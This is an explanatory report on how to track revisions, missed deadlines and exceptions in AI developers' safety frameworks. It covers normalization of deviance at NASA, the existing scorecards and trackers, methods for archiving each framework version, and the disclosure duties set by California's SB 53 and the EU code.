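# Tracking how AI developers' safety commitments change: version histories, missed deadlines and exceptions

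## What AI safety commitments are and how they can weaken in small steps

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these documents themselves, at first without any law requiring it, and they can rewrite them. They can also miss the dates they set, or go ahead without doing what the text requires. Anyone outside a company who wants to know how far they can still rely on its promises needs a dated record, or ledger, of these rewrites, missed dates and exceptions.

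### Inside a single commitment

The core of most frameworks is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

In Karnofsky's worked example, a model could coach a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If the coaching would give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting this help. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model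 and let anyone with a copy run it, so that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even store it.

The rule leaves a lot to decide. Developers can't ask novices to build a weapon, so they use substitute tests. These are mostly sets of questions about chemistry and biology; laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins are also possible, but they are slow and expensive. Because the substitutes are easier than building a weapon, a low score is reassuring, but a high score does little to establish that the danger is real. A developer may choose to act well before the danger is certain, which leaves a buffer. Someone has to choose the tests, the size of the buffer, the team that attacks the safeguards, and the point at which the attack counts as a failure. Any of these choices can change later while the wording of the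 rule stays the same.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, compares twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include safeguards for released models, and nine set capability thresholds. All twelve also provide for updates to the policy, but only nine include conditions for halting a release, and only eight include conditions for halting development.

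### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between that date and 8 July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks, and OpenAI marked its first one "Beta".

The larger push came in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of promises. AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents, includes the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. They also agreed that their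 approaches "may evolve" and that they would publicly explain any changes and the reasons for them.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six of the sixteen original signatories are not on that list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law.

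### Normalization of deviance

The best-known account of how a careful organisation can gradually lose its standards comes from the space shuttle programme. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, and that it was 36°F at liftoff. A presidential commission described managers who had broken rules to keep to a schedule.

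The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose to study the Challenger case because it looked like organisational misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how her research contradicted that idea in its thirteenth month. She had closely examined the three most controversial rule violations and found that the people involved had followed NASA's rules. In 1985, for instance, managers put a "launch constraint" on the boosters after one flight had extensive O-ring damage, and the project manager then waived it before each remaining flight until Challenger. The commissioners took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed and recorded document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra engineering review.

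Vaughan reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and repeatedly found the same five steps: a sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the damage they had accepted became the standard for the next decision. The engineers who opposed the final launch had written the risk assessments used for earlier launches. Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment". She named the process the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat repeated departures from its standards as normal.

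She gives three causes and argues that none would have been enough alone. Precedent built up a shared belief that the risk was acceptable. Engineers and managers traded safety against cost and schedule as a normal part of their work. The organisation's structure also hid how serious the problem was, an effect she calls structural secrecy. At the lowest level of the pre-launch review, engineers argued for whole days over thick packs of charts, but by the top level this had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes.

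In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the same pattern as in the Challenger accident. The shuttle's designers had expected neither damaging foam strikes nor eroding O-rings. After the first incident, engineers concluded that the vehicle could tolerate the damage. That decision became a precedent, and staff examined later incidents one at a time. NASA also downgraded the problems in its official records. In October 2002 managers gave a large foam loss a lower status than they had given earlier ones, and in the month before Challenger's launch NASA had closed the O-ring joint out of its problem-reporting system. In section 8.6 the Board concludes that each decision by itself had seemed correct, routine, even insignificant, yet "the cumulative effect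 was stunning". NASA had no systematic procedure for spotting trends, and the Board was surprised at how long the agency took to put trend data together.

The Board's report agrees with Vaughan's theory but is not an independent test of it. Vaughan notes in *NASA Revisited* that she worked for the Board as a consultant and staff researcher and wrote a chapter of the report.

AI developers differ from NASA in two ways that limit the comparison. Shuttle engineers could inspect a scorched O-ring after each flight, whereas a model released with weak safeguards may leave nothing to inspect until someone misuses it. AI developers can also deliberately and publicly rewrite the standard itself, an option NASA's engineers mostly lacked, and doing so is different from slowly losing perspective. The shuttle cases show that small, well-documented, sincerely reasoned steps can add up to something nobody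 would have approved at the outset, but they are not evidence that this has happened at any AI company.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what they had changed, and found that developers left out weakenings more often than strengthenings. This is some evidence against structural secrecy, because if specialisation alone made the accounts incomplete, developers should omit all kinds of change about equally often. The finding fits better with a different theory, in which organisations show outsiders a formal structure that has become disconnected from what they do, though Zhu draws no conclusion about anyone's intent.

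### Four kinds of entry

Zhu uses the single commitment as the unit for a ledger to track. A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who is responsible, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. The ledger's keeper also needs a baseline, which is the version they compare all later versions against.

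A record of how a commitment changes should include four kinds of event. A revised text is a change of wording between one version and the next. A missed deadline is a date that passes before the developer has delivered what it promised for that date. An exception is a case in which the developer proceeds without meeting a requirement, whether or not anyone authorised it or wrote it down. A new reading is a change in what the developer takes the commitment to require, with no change in its wording. Two readings of the same term can differ widely. The commissioners thought NASA's "launch constraint" meant that flights must stop, while at NASA it meant that flights got an extra review.

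Comparing documents will reveal only the revised text. The other three leave the framework unchanged, and the evidence for them is in release dates, company statements and the test results published with each model.

In an invented example, a company publishes this commitment in January: "If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, we will not release it until an outside team has tried for two weeks to defeat its safeguards and failed. By June we will publish the test that decides whether a model has this ability." The ledger entries for the next year and a half are as follows.

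| Month | Kind of entry | What the company does | The reason it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Missed deadline | It does not publish the test. | The science is young and a bad test would mislead people. |
| October | New reading | It upgrades a released model without assessing it again, because it now takes "a model" to mean a newly trained one. | The upgrade is small. |
| February | Exception | It releases a new model before the outside team has finished. | The team started late, and its first week turned up nothing. |
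| May | Revised text | It replaces the two-week outside attack with "we have assessed its safeguards, with outside input where appropriate". | The wording now matches the way its staff work. |

A sensible person could defend any row of that table. By May, though, the company decides whether the "if" applies, using a test that nobody outside has seen. Upgrades are exempt, regardless of how many there are or how much they add up to. Where the "if" does apply, the company judges its own safeguards. The commitment still contains the words "we will not release it", but no outsider could now point to a result and show that the company has to stop.

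The early release of a model in February also made it easier to change the wording in May, because nothing bad had followed and the old wording had begun to look like a formality.

An auditor who checks the company against its current text the following month may well find full compliance. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the latest version accepts every unannounced change as part of the new baseline. The ledger's keeper still uses the January version for comparison.

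### Drift, erosion and learning

A kinder explanation, which also fits the same four rows and may be right, is that the January text was a poor rule. Somebody may have picked the two-week figure in a hurry. Perhaps no sound test existed by June, or few outside teams had the skills.

People who worked on the early frameworks expected the commitments to change. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky described the effort as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two. He also suggested that companies include escape clauses, which would release them if a rival not bound by the rules came close to building more capable models. Anthropic has described the right approach to governing these risks as "iterative", and Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its policy as the result of more than two years'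 experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

Some rules also work against their own purpose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the original design, under which Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Such a rule gives whoever assesses the model a strong reason to decide that it has not reached that level. Loosening the rule might conceivably make the assessments more honest.

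Version 3.0, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause, drew both descriptions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "abandoning many previous commitments". Karnofsky, who argued for the change, had already written in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the day of the release, that the company had always been able to revise the policy, though he granted that readers could easily get the impression it had bound itself not to. The two accounts are compatible, since people relied on the promise even though Anthropic had always had the right to revise it.

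Drift is the total movement of a developer's commitments and practice away from the baseline, whether it strengthens or weakens protection. Erosion is drift that leaves less protection than before. Dated documents can establish much of the drift, but showing erosion also requires an argument about what the old commitment achieved in practice and what, if anything, replaced it.

In Zhu's main count, which covers twelve pairs of consecutive versions, 75 percent of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. This is strong evidence of drift, mostly in one direction. The count is a much less reliable measure of lost protection, because it gives trivial and vital commitments the same weight and leaves out 173 commitments that the developers added. Language models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks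 on it. Zhu settled the disputes, and no second person coded the texts. In three of the twelve pairs, weakenings were in the minority.

The shuttle cases suggest looking at why a standard changed. The Board found that NASA's engineers understood what was happening to the O-rings and the foam but never why. They accepted more damage because earlier flights had returned safely. A change reflects learning if somebody discovered something new about the hazard or the test that would have justified the change even if nobody had yet departed from the rule. The invented company would meet that test if it changed its rule because a study showed that outside teams find nothing its own staff miss, but not if it did so because February's release went well.

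## The existing trackers and ratings, and what each one records

Several groups outside the AI companies already collect some of the information that belongs in a ledger of safety commitments. Some log events, such as an edit to a safety framework or an alleged breach. Others periodically describe or grade the frameworks. The grades are useful for comparing companies but are a poor guide to how one company has changed.

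### Logs of edits, breaches and deadlines

Watchtower, a dashboard run by the watchdog group The Midas Project, comes closest to a ledger. It tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher sorts recent cases, the latest from February 2026, by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. These categories roughly match three kinds of ledger entry: new interpretations of a rule, exceptions to it and revisions of its text.

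A log like this records the breaches somebody noticed but not the many times a company kept its promises, so a company with few entries may have behaved well or may just have escaped attention. The violations it lists are also allegations. In one case OpenAI replied that the wording of its own framework was "ambiguous", and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships. An entry can serve as a lead for anyone keeping a ledger, but it needs checking against the framework and the company's reply.

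The group tracks missed deadlines in a separate project, the Seoul Commitment Tracker. The Midas Project (2025) checked the sixteen companies that had made promises at the Seoul summit, and reported in February 2025 that most had not fully kept them. Because the tracker starts from a list of signatories, it includes companies that published nothing, which a log of edits would miss because there is no text to compare. The findings don't cover changes that companies made to their frameworks after February 2025.

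ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* uses software to detect changes in the policies of 59 AI platforms, including their safety frameworks, and keeps the old versions. It was still logging changes in autumn 2026. Most of the changes it records have little to do with severe risk. Recent entries concern privacy policies and terms of service, and one rated "high" begins with a change to the company name in xAI's terms. The observatory could alert someone keeping a ledger that a page has changed, but a person would still have to decide whether the change is material.

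### Catalogues and scorecards

METR's catalogue of common elements lists nine elements that a framework may include, marks which of the twelve developers' texts have each one, and quotes the passages, but gives no grades. METR first published it in August 2024, when it covered three policies. The December 2025 version adds extracts from California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which require developers to have such frameworks. Its table of threat models also gives the version numbers of the three frameworks that have one, which helps anyone looking for a baseline.

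An element can be present but weak. For example, METR counts xAI among the nine developers with capability thresholds, although the sentence it quotes from xAI describes thresholds the company "may utilize".

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone, collecting public information on what AI companies were doing about safety and scoring them on it. He has posted a notice that he stopped maintaining the site as of September 2025. When he launched the final version, in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, which is still the best way to use it. His companion site, announced in *I made a new safety scorecard*, examined the companies' own tests for dangerous capabilities and was also last updated in September 2025.

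Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how transparent developers are about their models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, lists editions of the index from October 2023 and May 2024. The index is relevant to only the part of a commitment that covers what the developer will disclose, so a company could score well while openly publishing a weaker commitment.

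The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out about twice a year. The fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, and the institute averaged these into a score on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades stay confidential, so outsiders can't work out which piece of evidence affected a grade.

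Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers who are seriously worried about advanced AI. It also reports Mistral's objection that the Index, which ranked the company last, penalises its approach of releasing model weights so that customers can build in the safety controls they need. Both points affect how far to trust a grade in any one edition, but they matter less for changes between editions, because most of the panel stayed the same.

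Only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. The institute took these indicators and the supporting evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that runs its own ratings. Agreement between the two about a framework therefore counts for less than agreement between independent raters.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

SaferAI's ratings, last updated in July 2026, are the most detailed of these efforts. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and scores the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the researchers call them an aspirational benchmark.

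Each criterion has a checklist, and each framework receives one of seven marks for each criterion: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0, and one that covers it moderately well with important gaps gets 50. Wording such as "we may consider" earns less than "we will". The researchers weight each criterion by their own view of its importance, and combine the criteria into four dimensions that count equally. One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

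Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI (33), G42 (24), Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), xAI and NVIDIA (16 each), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8). The median was 18 percent. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

The researchers also calculated that an imaginary company would score 54 percent if it copied the best existing text on every criterion. They call this score the peer ceiling.

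| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and modelling how they lead to harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a tolerable level of risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
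| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what outsiders learn | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The ceiling helps separate two reasons for a low score. In risk governance, most of what the researchers look for has already been written down by at least one company, but the others have not adopted it. In risk analysis, the best passages from all the companies combined reach only 39 percent, so the methods may not exist yet. Companies outside the best-known five hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The five may have something to learn from them, or, as Stelling and colleagues point out, ambitious promises may be easier to publish when nobody is pressing a company to keep them.

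Nearly all the frameworks share some gaps. Nine of the twelve score 0 on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and the other three score at most 10. Every company scores below 25 percent on stating how much risk it will tolerate in terms an outsider could verify. Most frameworks use discretionary language about pausing.

These scores reflect only what the companies wrote. xAI has one of the highest scores for promising to publish its risk assessments, at 75 percent, but according to the same paper it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results. Conversely, a company that does more than it promises would be underrated. The scores also don't measure whether the processes described in a framework are any good, so a company gets credit for having a threshold even if it is set too high to catch anything.

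### Two revisions that moved scores

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and the researchers rescored them. In two tables they set old wording beside new and name the criteria on which the company lost marks.

Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside teams attack its safeguards. It now says only that it "may" give such teams, or government agencies, unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases with "we may notify". xAI lost marks for these changes on outside verification, external auditing, escalation procedures and information sharing.

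For Google DeepMind, which moved from version 2.0 to 3.0 in September 2025, the researchers list five changes:

- Version 2.0 named the evidence that monitoring after release should draw on, such as attempted misuse. Version 3.0 mentions only "post-market monitoring".
- The company's safety case, its written argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" in the old text and "may be updated if deemed necessary" in the new one.
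- Several capability thresholds lost precision. One had referred to AI research speeding up to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, and now refers to "historical rates".
- The company may now justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models.
- Three named councils became an "appropriate governance function".

The researchers object that neither revision came with a clear justification, so outsiders cannot tell adaptation from weakening. They don't accuse either company of becoming less careful, since a company might simplify its public text while improving what it does internally. They contrast these revisions with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which came with a long public explanation.

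The tables give the direction of each change in score but not its size, so they don't show how the revisions affected the totals. An earlier round of the ratings, which appears to predate both revisions, allows a rough comparison. In that round, xAI scored 18 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, according to a press report copied on the Longterm Wiki. In the paper, xAI scores 16 percent and Google DeepMind still scores 20 percent, despite the five changes.

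Differences this small are hard to interpret because the researchers' judgement also changes. An earlier version of the paper gave Anthropic 35 percent and put the peer ceiling at 52. Anthropic's score then fell by one point, although the researchers were scoring the same text. xAI's two-point drop is barely larger. The quotations in the tables are much better evidence of change than the totals.

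### Why one score cannot show drift

A score describes a company's commitments on a single date, so it can't show how they have changed. OpenAI's first framework, for example, included a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk. Stelling and colleagues mention this in a footnote to their finding that almost no company now makes a similar commitment. OpenAI's current score on that criterion doesn't show that the company once made this promise and later dropped it.

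The obvious remedy is to compare two scores from different dates, and this runs into several problems.

The score may apply to a text that is no longer in force. Stelling and colleagues rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 and had issued four further versions by 8 July. METR's December 2025 catalogue also relies on version 2.2 when it lists Anthropic among the eight developers with conditions for halting development. Even the Future of Life Institute's summer edition was soon out of date. Axios reported on it on 7 July, and Anthropic published version 3.4 the next day.

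The 34 percent score is for Anthropic's voluntary policy, so it doesn't rate what Anthropic is legally bound to do. Anthropic published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with California's law. Stelling and colleagues rated the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive, and Gallagher describes the legal framework as much thinner.

Raters also revise their criteria. The first edition of the AI Safety Index had 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The December 2025 edition had 35, and the July 2026 edition added two, on safety incidents and military use. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published, but the later ones cover only the company's framework. Stein-Perlman rebuilt his scorecard from scratch. These changes may all have been improvements, but any of them could change a company's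 score without the company doing anything.

The last problem would remain even if the raters never changed their criteria, because points gained for a new policy can offset points lost for an old one. SaferAI doesn't weight its 65 criteria equally, but if it did, each would be worth about 1.5 points out of 100. A company that scored 75 percent for a firm promise to stop development, and then deleted the promise, would lose 1.2 points. It could regain them by going from 0 to 75 percent on internal audit. Its total would then be the same as before, even though it had dropped the one rule that could have forced it to stop.

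Something similar happened to Anthropic's grades. The Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2025) in December, two months before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and the next edition in July.

| Domain | Anthropic, December 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B- |
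| Existential safety | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B- | B |
| Information sharing | A- | B+ |
| **Overall score** | **2.67** | **2.66** |

The overall score moved by a hundredth of a point, and the grade for safety frameworks went up. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the July edition recommends that Anthropic reverse it. But the reviewers also found Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies', with defined thresholds, an officer responsible for the policy, and outside review of its risk reports. They were grading the whole framework against an absolute standard, and by that standard a B- may be quite reasonable.

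Safety frameworks are one of six equally weighted domains, so even if the panel had lowered Anthropic's grade in that domain by a full letter for dropping the pause, the company's overall score would have fallen by only 0.17.

Meta's grade for safety frameworks also rose, from D+ to C-, although the July edition lists it among the companies that have backed away from pausing. Anthropic's case is clearer because the company made its change between the two editions.

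### Which source to use for which question

The written comments and quotations behind a score are usually more useful than the score for tracking change. Stelling and colleagues publish a reason for each of their judgements, over 100,000 words in all, and the Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence it gave its reviewers. Readers can compare two editions of either line by line.

| Question | Where to look | Latest date found | What to watch for |
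|---|---|---|---|
| Has a company changed its policy or allegedly broken it? | Watchtower, as Gallagher describes it | Cases to February 2026 | Holds only what somebody noticed; violations are allegations |
| Did a company deliver what it promised in Seoul? | Seoul Commitment Tracker, from The Midas Project | February 2025 | Later changes to the frameworks |
| Has the text of a policy page changed at all? | ConductAtlas | Autumn 2026 | Many trivial changes |
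| Which companies have a given kind of commitment, and in what words? | METR | December 2025 | Weak wording counts as present |
| How complete is a framework, criterion by criterion? | SaferAI's ratings, with the method in Stelling and colleagues | July 2026 for the ratings | Which version they scored; text only, not practice |
| How does a company compare with others on safety overall? | Future of Life Institute | July 2026, with evidence to 3 June | Averages hide gains and losses |
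| How transparent are developers about their models? | Foundation Model Transparency Index | May 2024 is the latest edition the institute lists | Does not follow individual promises |
| What were companies doing about safety before autumn 2025? | AI Lab Watch, by Stein-Perlman | September 2025 | No longer maintained |
| How often do companies leave changes out of their own accounts? | Zhu's *Silent Revision* | 2026 | Language models did much of the coding |
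| Has one particular commitment weakened since a given date? | The dated versions of the framework itself | Depends on the company | No overall score can answer this |

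## Collecting every version, and what the law obliges developers to publish

Showing that a commitment has weakened requires the old text and the new one, each with a date. Both can be hard to get because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number, move a promise into another document, or take old texts offline. New laws oblige the largest developers to publish their frameworks and justify revisions, but outsiders still have to do much of the record-keeping.

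### How to build the archive

The best example to follow is the collection Zhu assembled to study unannounced changes. It lists 52 documents from twelve developers: 43 versions of the frameworks and nine companion documents, which developers publish alongside their frameworks. The procedure has five steps.

1. List the versions before downloading anything. Start with the developer's framework page and version history, then read its announcement posts, then check when the Internet Archive captured the page. Other people's trackers can suggest a version to look for, but they shouldn't be the only evidence that it existed. Nor should a gap in the numbering: the earliest Meta framework in the collection is version 1.1.
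2. Download each file exactly as the developer published it, and extract a plain-text copy for comparison.
3. Look in the Internet Archive for any file the developer no longer offers.
4. Calculate a cryptographic hash of each file, and record it with the developer's name, the version label, the date and the place the file came from.
5. Save the developer's own account of the revision beside the new version, with its source and the date of retrieval.

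A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the code, so a reader who downloads the framework later can check whether it is the same file that Zhu used. The hash can't prove that the developer published the file. A copy held by a third party such as the Internet Archive is better evidence of that than one that has only been on the ledger keeper's disk.

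Thirty-five of the documents came from the developers and fourteen from the Internet Archive. Zhu could not retrieve the other three. The Archive's copies can date a change only to the interval between two captures.

Developers publish accounts of their revisions in different places. OpenAI listed twelve changes in an appendix to its second framework. Google DeepMind described its September 2025 revision in a blog post. Anthropic published redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every change to the text, for five of its revisions. Zhu found no account for four of the nineteen revisions in the collection, all four by xAI. Only the developer's own publications count, so an employee's personal post about a new version doesn't qualify. If the keeper finds no account, they should note where they looked and when.

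Zhu leaves out model cards because they report what a developer did with one model at one time. A ledger that also tracks missed deadlines and exceptions will need model cards, and can store them in the same way.

Software can check a dozen companies' pages every day, which is impractical by hand. Open Terms Archive runs a collection that has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025. Its description doesn't mention safety frameworks, so anyone relying on it should first confirm that it includes the right pages. The project invites volunteers to add more documents. Frequent checks matter because some versions last only a day or two, as when Anthropic and xAI each replaced a new framework within two days of its date. Those edits were trivial, but someone checking once a month would have had no earlier version to compare and couldn't have known that.

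### Same label, different text

Zhu found nine cases, involving seven developers, in which a developer published a changed file at the same address or under the same version label as the earlier one. In eight of them, the collection's copy of the earlier file came from the Internet Archive. Most of the edits were harmless. For example, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired some garbled text.

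Meta's edits were more substantial. It published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, and by 28 March it had replaced the file without changing the version number. Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so a model that only equalled the most capable ones was no longer covered. It had also changed the condition for stopping a release from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". Zhu's main text describes two of the nine replacements as material, but the detailed table lists both material changes under this one file.

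Anyone who cites version 1.1 of Meta's framework could therefore mean either of two texts that cover different models. A ledger entry should give the hash or capture date as well as the version number. Zhu adds a new row for each replacement and keeps the earlier row.

Some edits are harder to classify. For example, Meta changed "i.e." to "e.g." in the definition of one criterion, which turned a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu judged this immaterial, but another reader might reasonably disagree.

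Comparing versions automatically can also produce false alarms. OpenAI's April 2025 PDF had a duplicate of one passage hidden under the visible text, so the plain-text copy contained the passage twice. A program comparing that copy with the June file could report a deletion that no reader of the page would have noticed. This is a good reason to keep the original PDFs as well as the extracted text.

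### Commitments that move and texts that disappear

A commitment missing from a new version may have moved to another document. Zhu's collection includes nine companion documents, eight from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said that the company expected its security audits to include tests by independent expert attackers and sample checks of whether its controls worked. Version 3.0 has no such passage, and Zhu's first round of coding recorded it as removed. A later check found a counterpart in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to satisfy California's law. The framework says that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", so Zhu changed the code from removed to relocated. The new wording is less specific, and Anthropic's account of version 3.0 did not point readers to it.

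Version 3.0 came out on 24 February 2026, but the passage Zhu found is in version 2 of the compliance framework, dated 24 July. Anthropic had issued three earlier versions of the framework, in December, March and June, but had withdrawn them all from the portal by the time Zhu collected the texts. Those three documents are missing from the collection, so an outsider can't tell whether the audit passage was already in the framework on the day it left the main policy.

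According to the changelog in the July document, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four of its risk categories in March. It revised the tier for automated AI research in June and again in July, and the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in June. The changelog doesn't include the earlier wording, so only readers who saved the previous versions can compare the old thresholds with the new ones.

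### What California requires

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies in full only to a "large frontier developer". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors.

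The law lets the company decide how demanding its framework is. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July draft, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. The final text has no such standards either.

Several of its duties produce material for a ledger:

- The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.
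- By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances is exempt.
- If it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to recover it.

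A justification has to explain why a framework changed but doesn't have to list what changed, and Zhu found that developers' accounts of changes were no more complete after the law took effect than before. The law also doesn't define "material modification". Because a company has up to 30 days to publish, a ledger should record the date a change took effect separately from the date the new text appeared online.

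Companies may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Anyone archiving these documents should mark such passages as redacted, because the commitments in them may still be in force. The law doesn't require companies to keep superseded versions online, so Anthropic's removal of its earlier compliance frameworks doesn't appear to violate it.

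Some of the most useful information never becomes public. Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months by default. These summaries and the reports of serious incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on the incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

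The July amendments to the bill would have required a yearly outside audit, starting in 2030, of whether each developer was following its own framework, but the final law has no audit requirement. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption, and removed assessments of internally used models from public view. For the smallest company that the law fully covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

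Even so, the 30-day rule gives outsiders, such as journalists and officials, a specific document to ask for. xAI revised its framework on 30 June 2026. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no published account of them. This doesn't prove a breach, because the law may not treat the changes as a material modification of the whole framework, and the search may have missed a document. But if xAI meets the revenue threshold and the modification was material, its justification was due by the end of July.

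### The European code and New York's law

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice binds only the companies that sign it. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and give each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. The deadline is shorter than California's 30 days, and a changelog should contain more than the justification California requires. However, a changelog can satisfy the rule with a general line about "procedural commitments" that doesn't specify which ones changed. Because signatories send their updates to the AI Office, it may have a complete series of versions that the public lacks.

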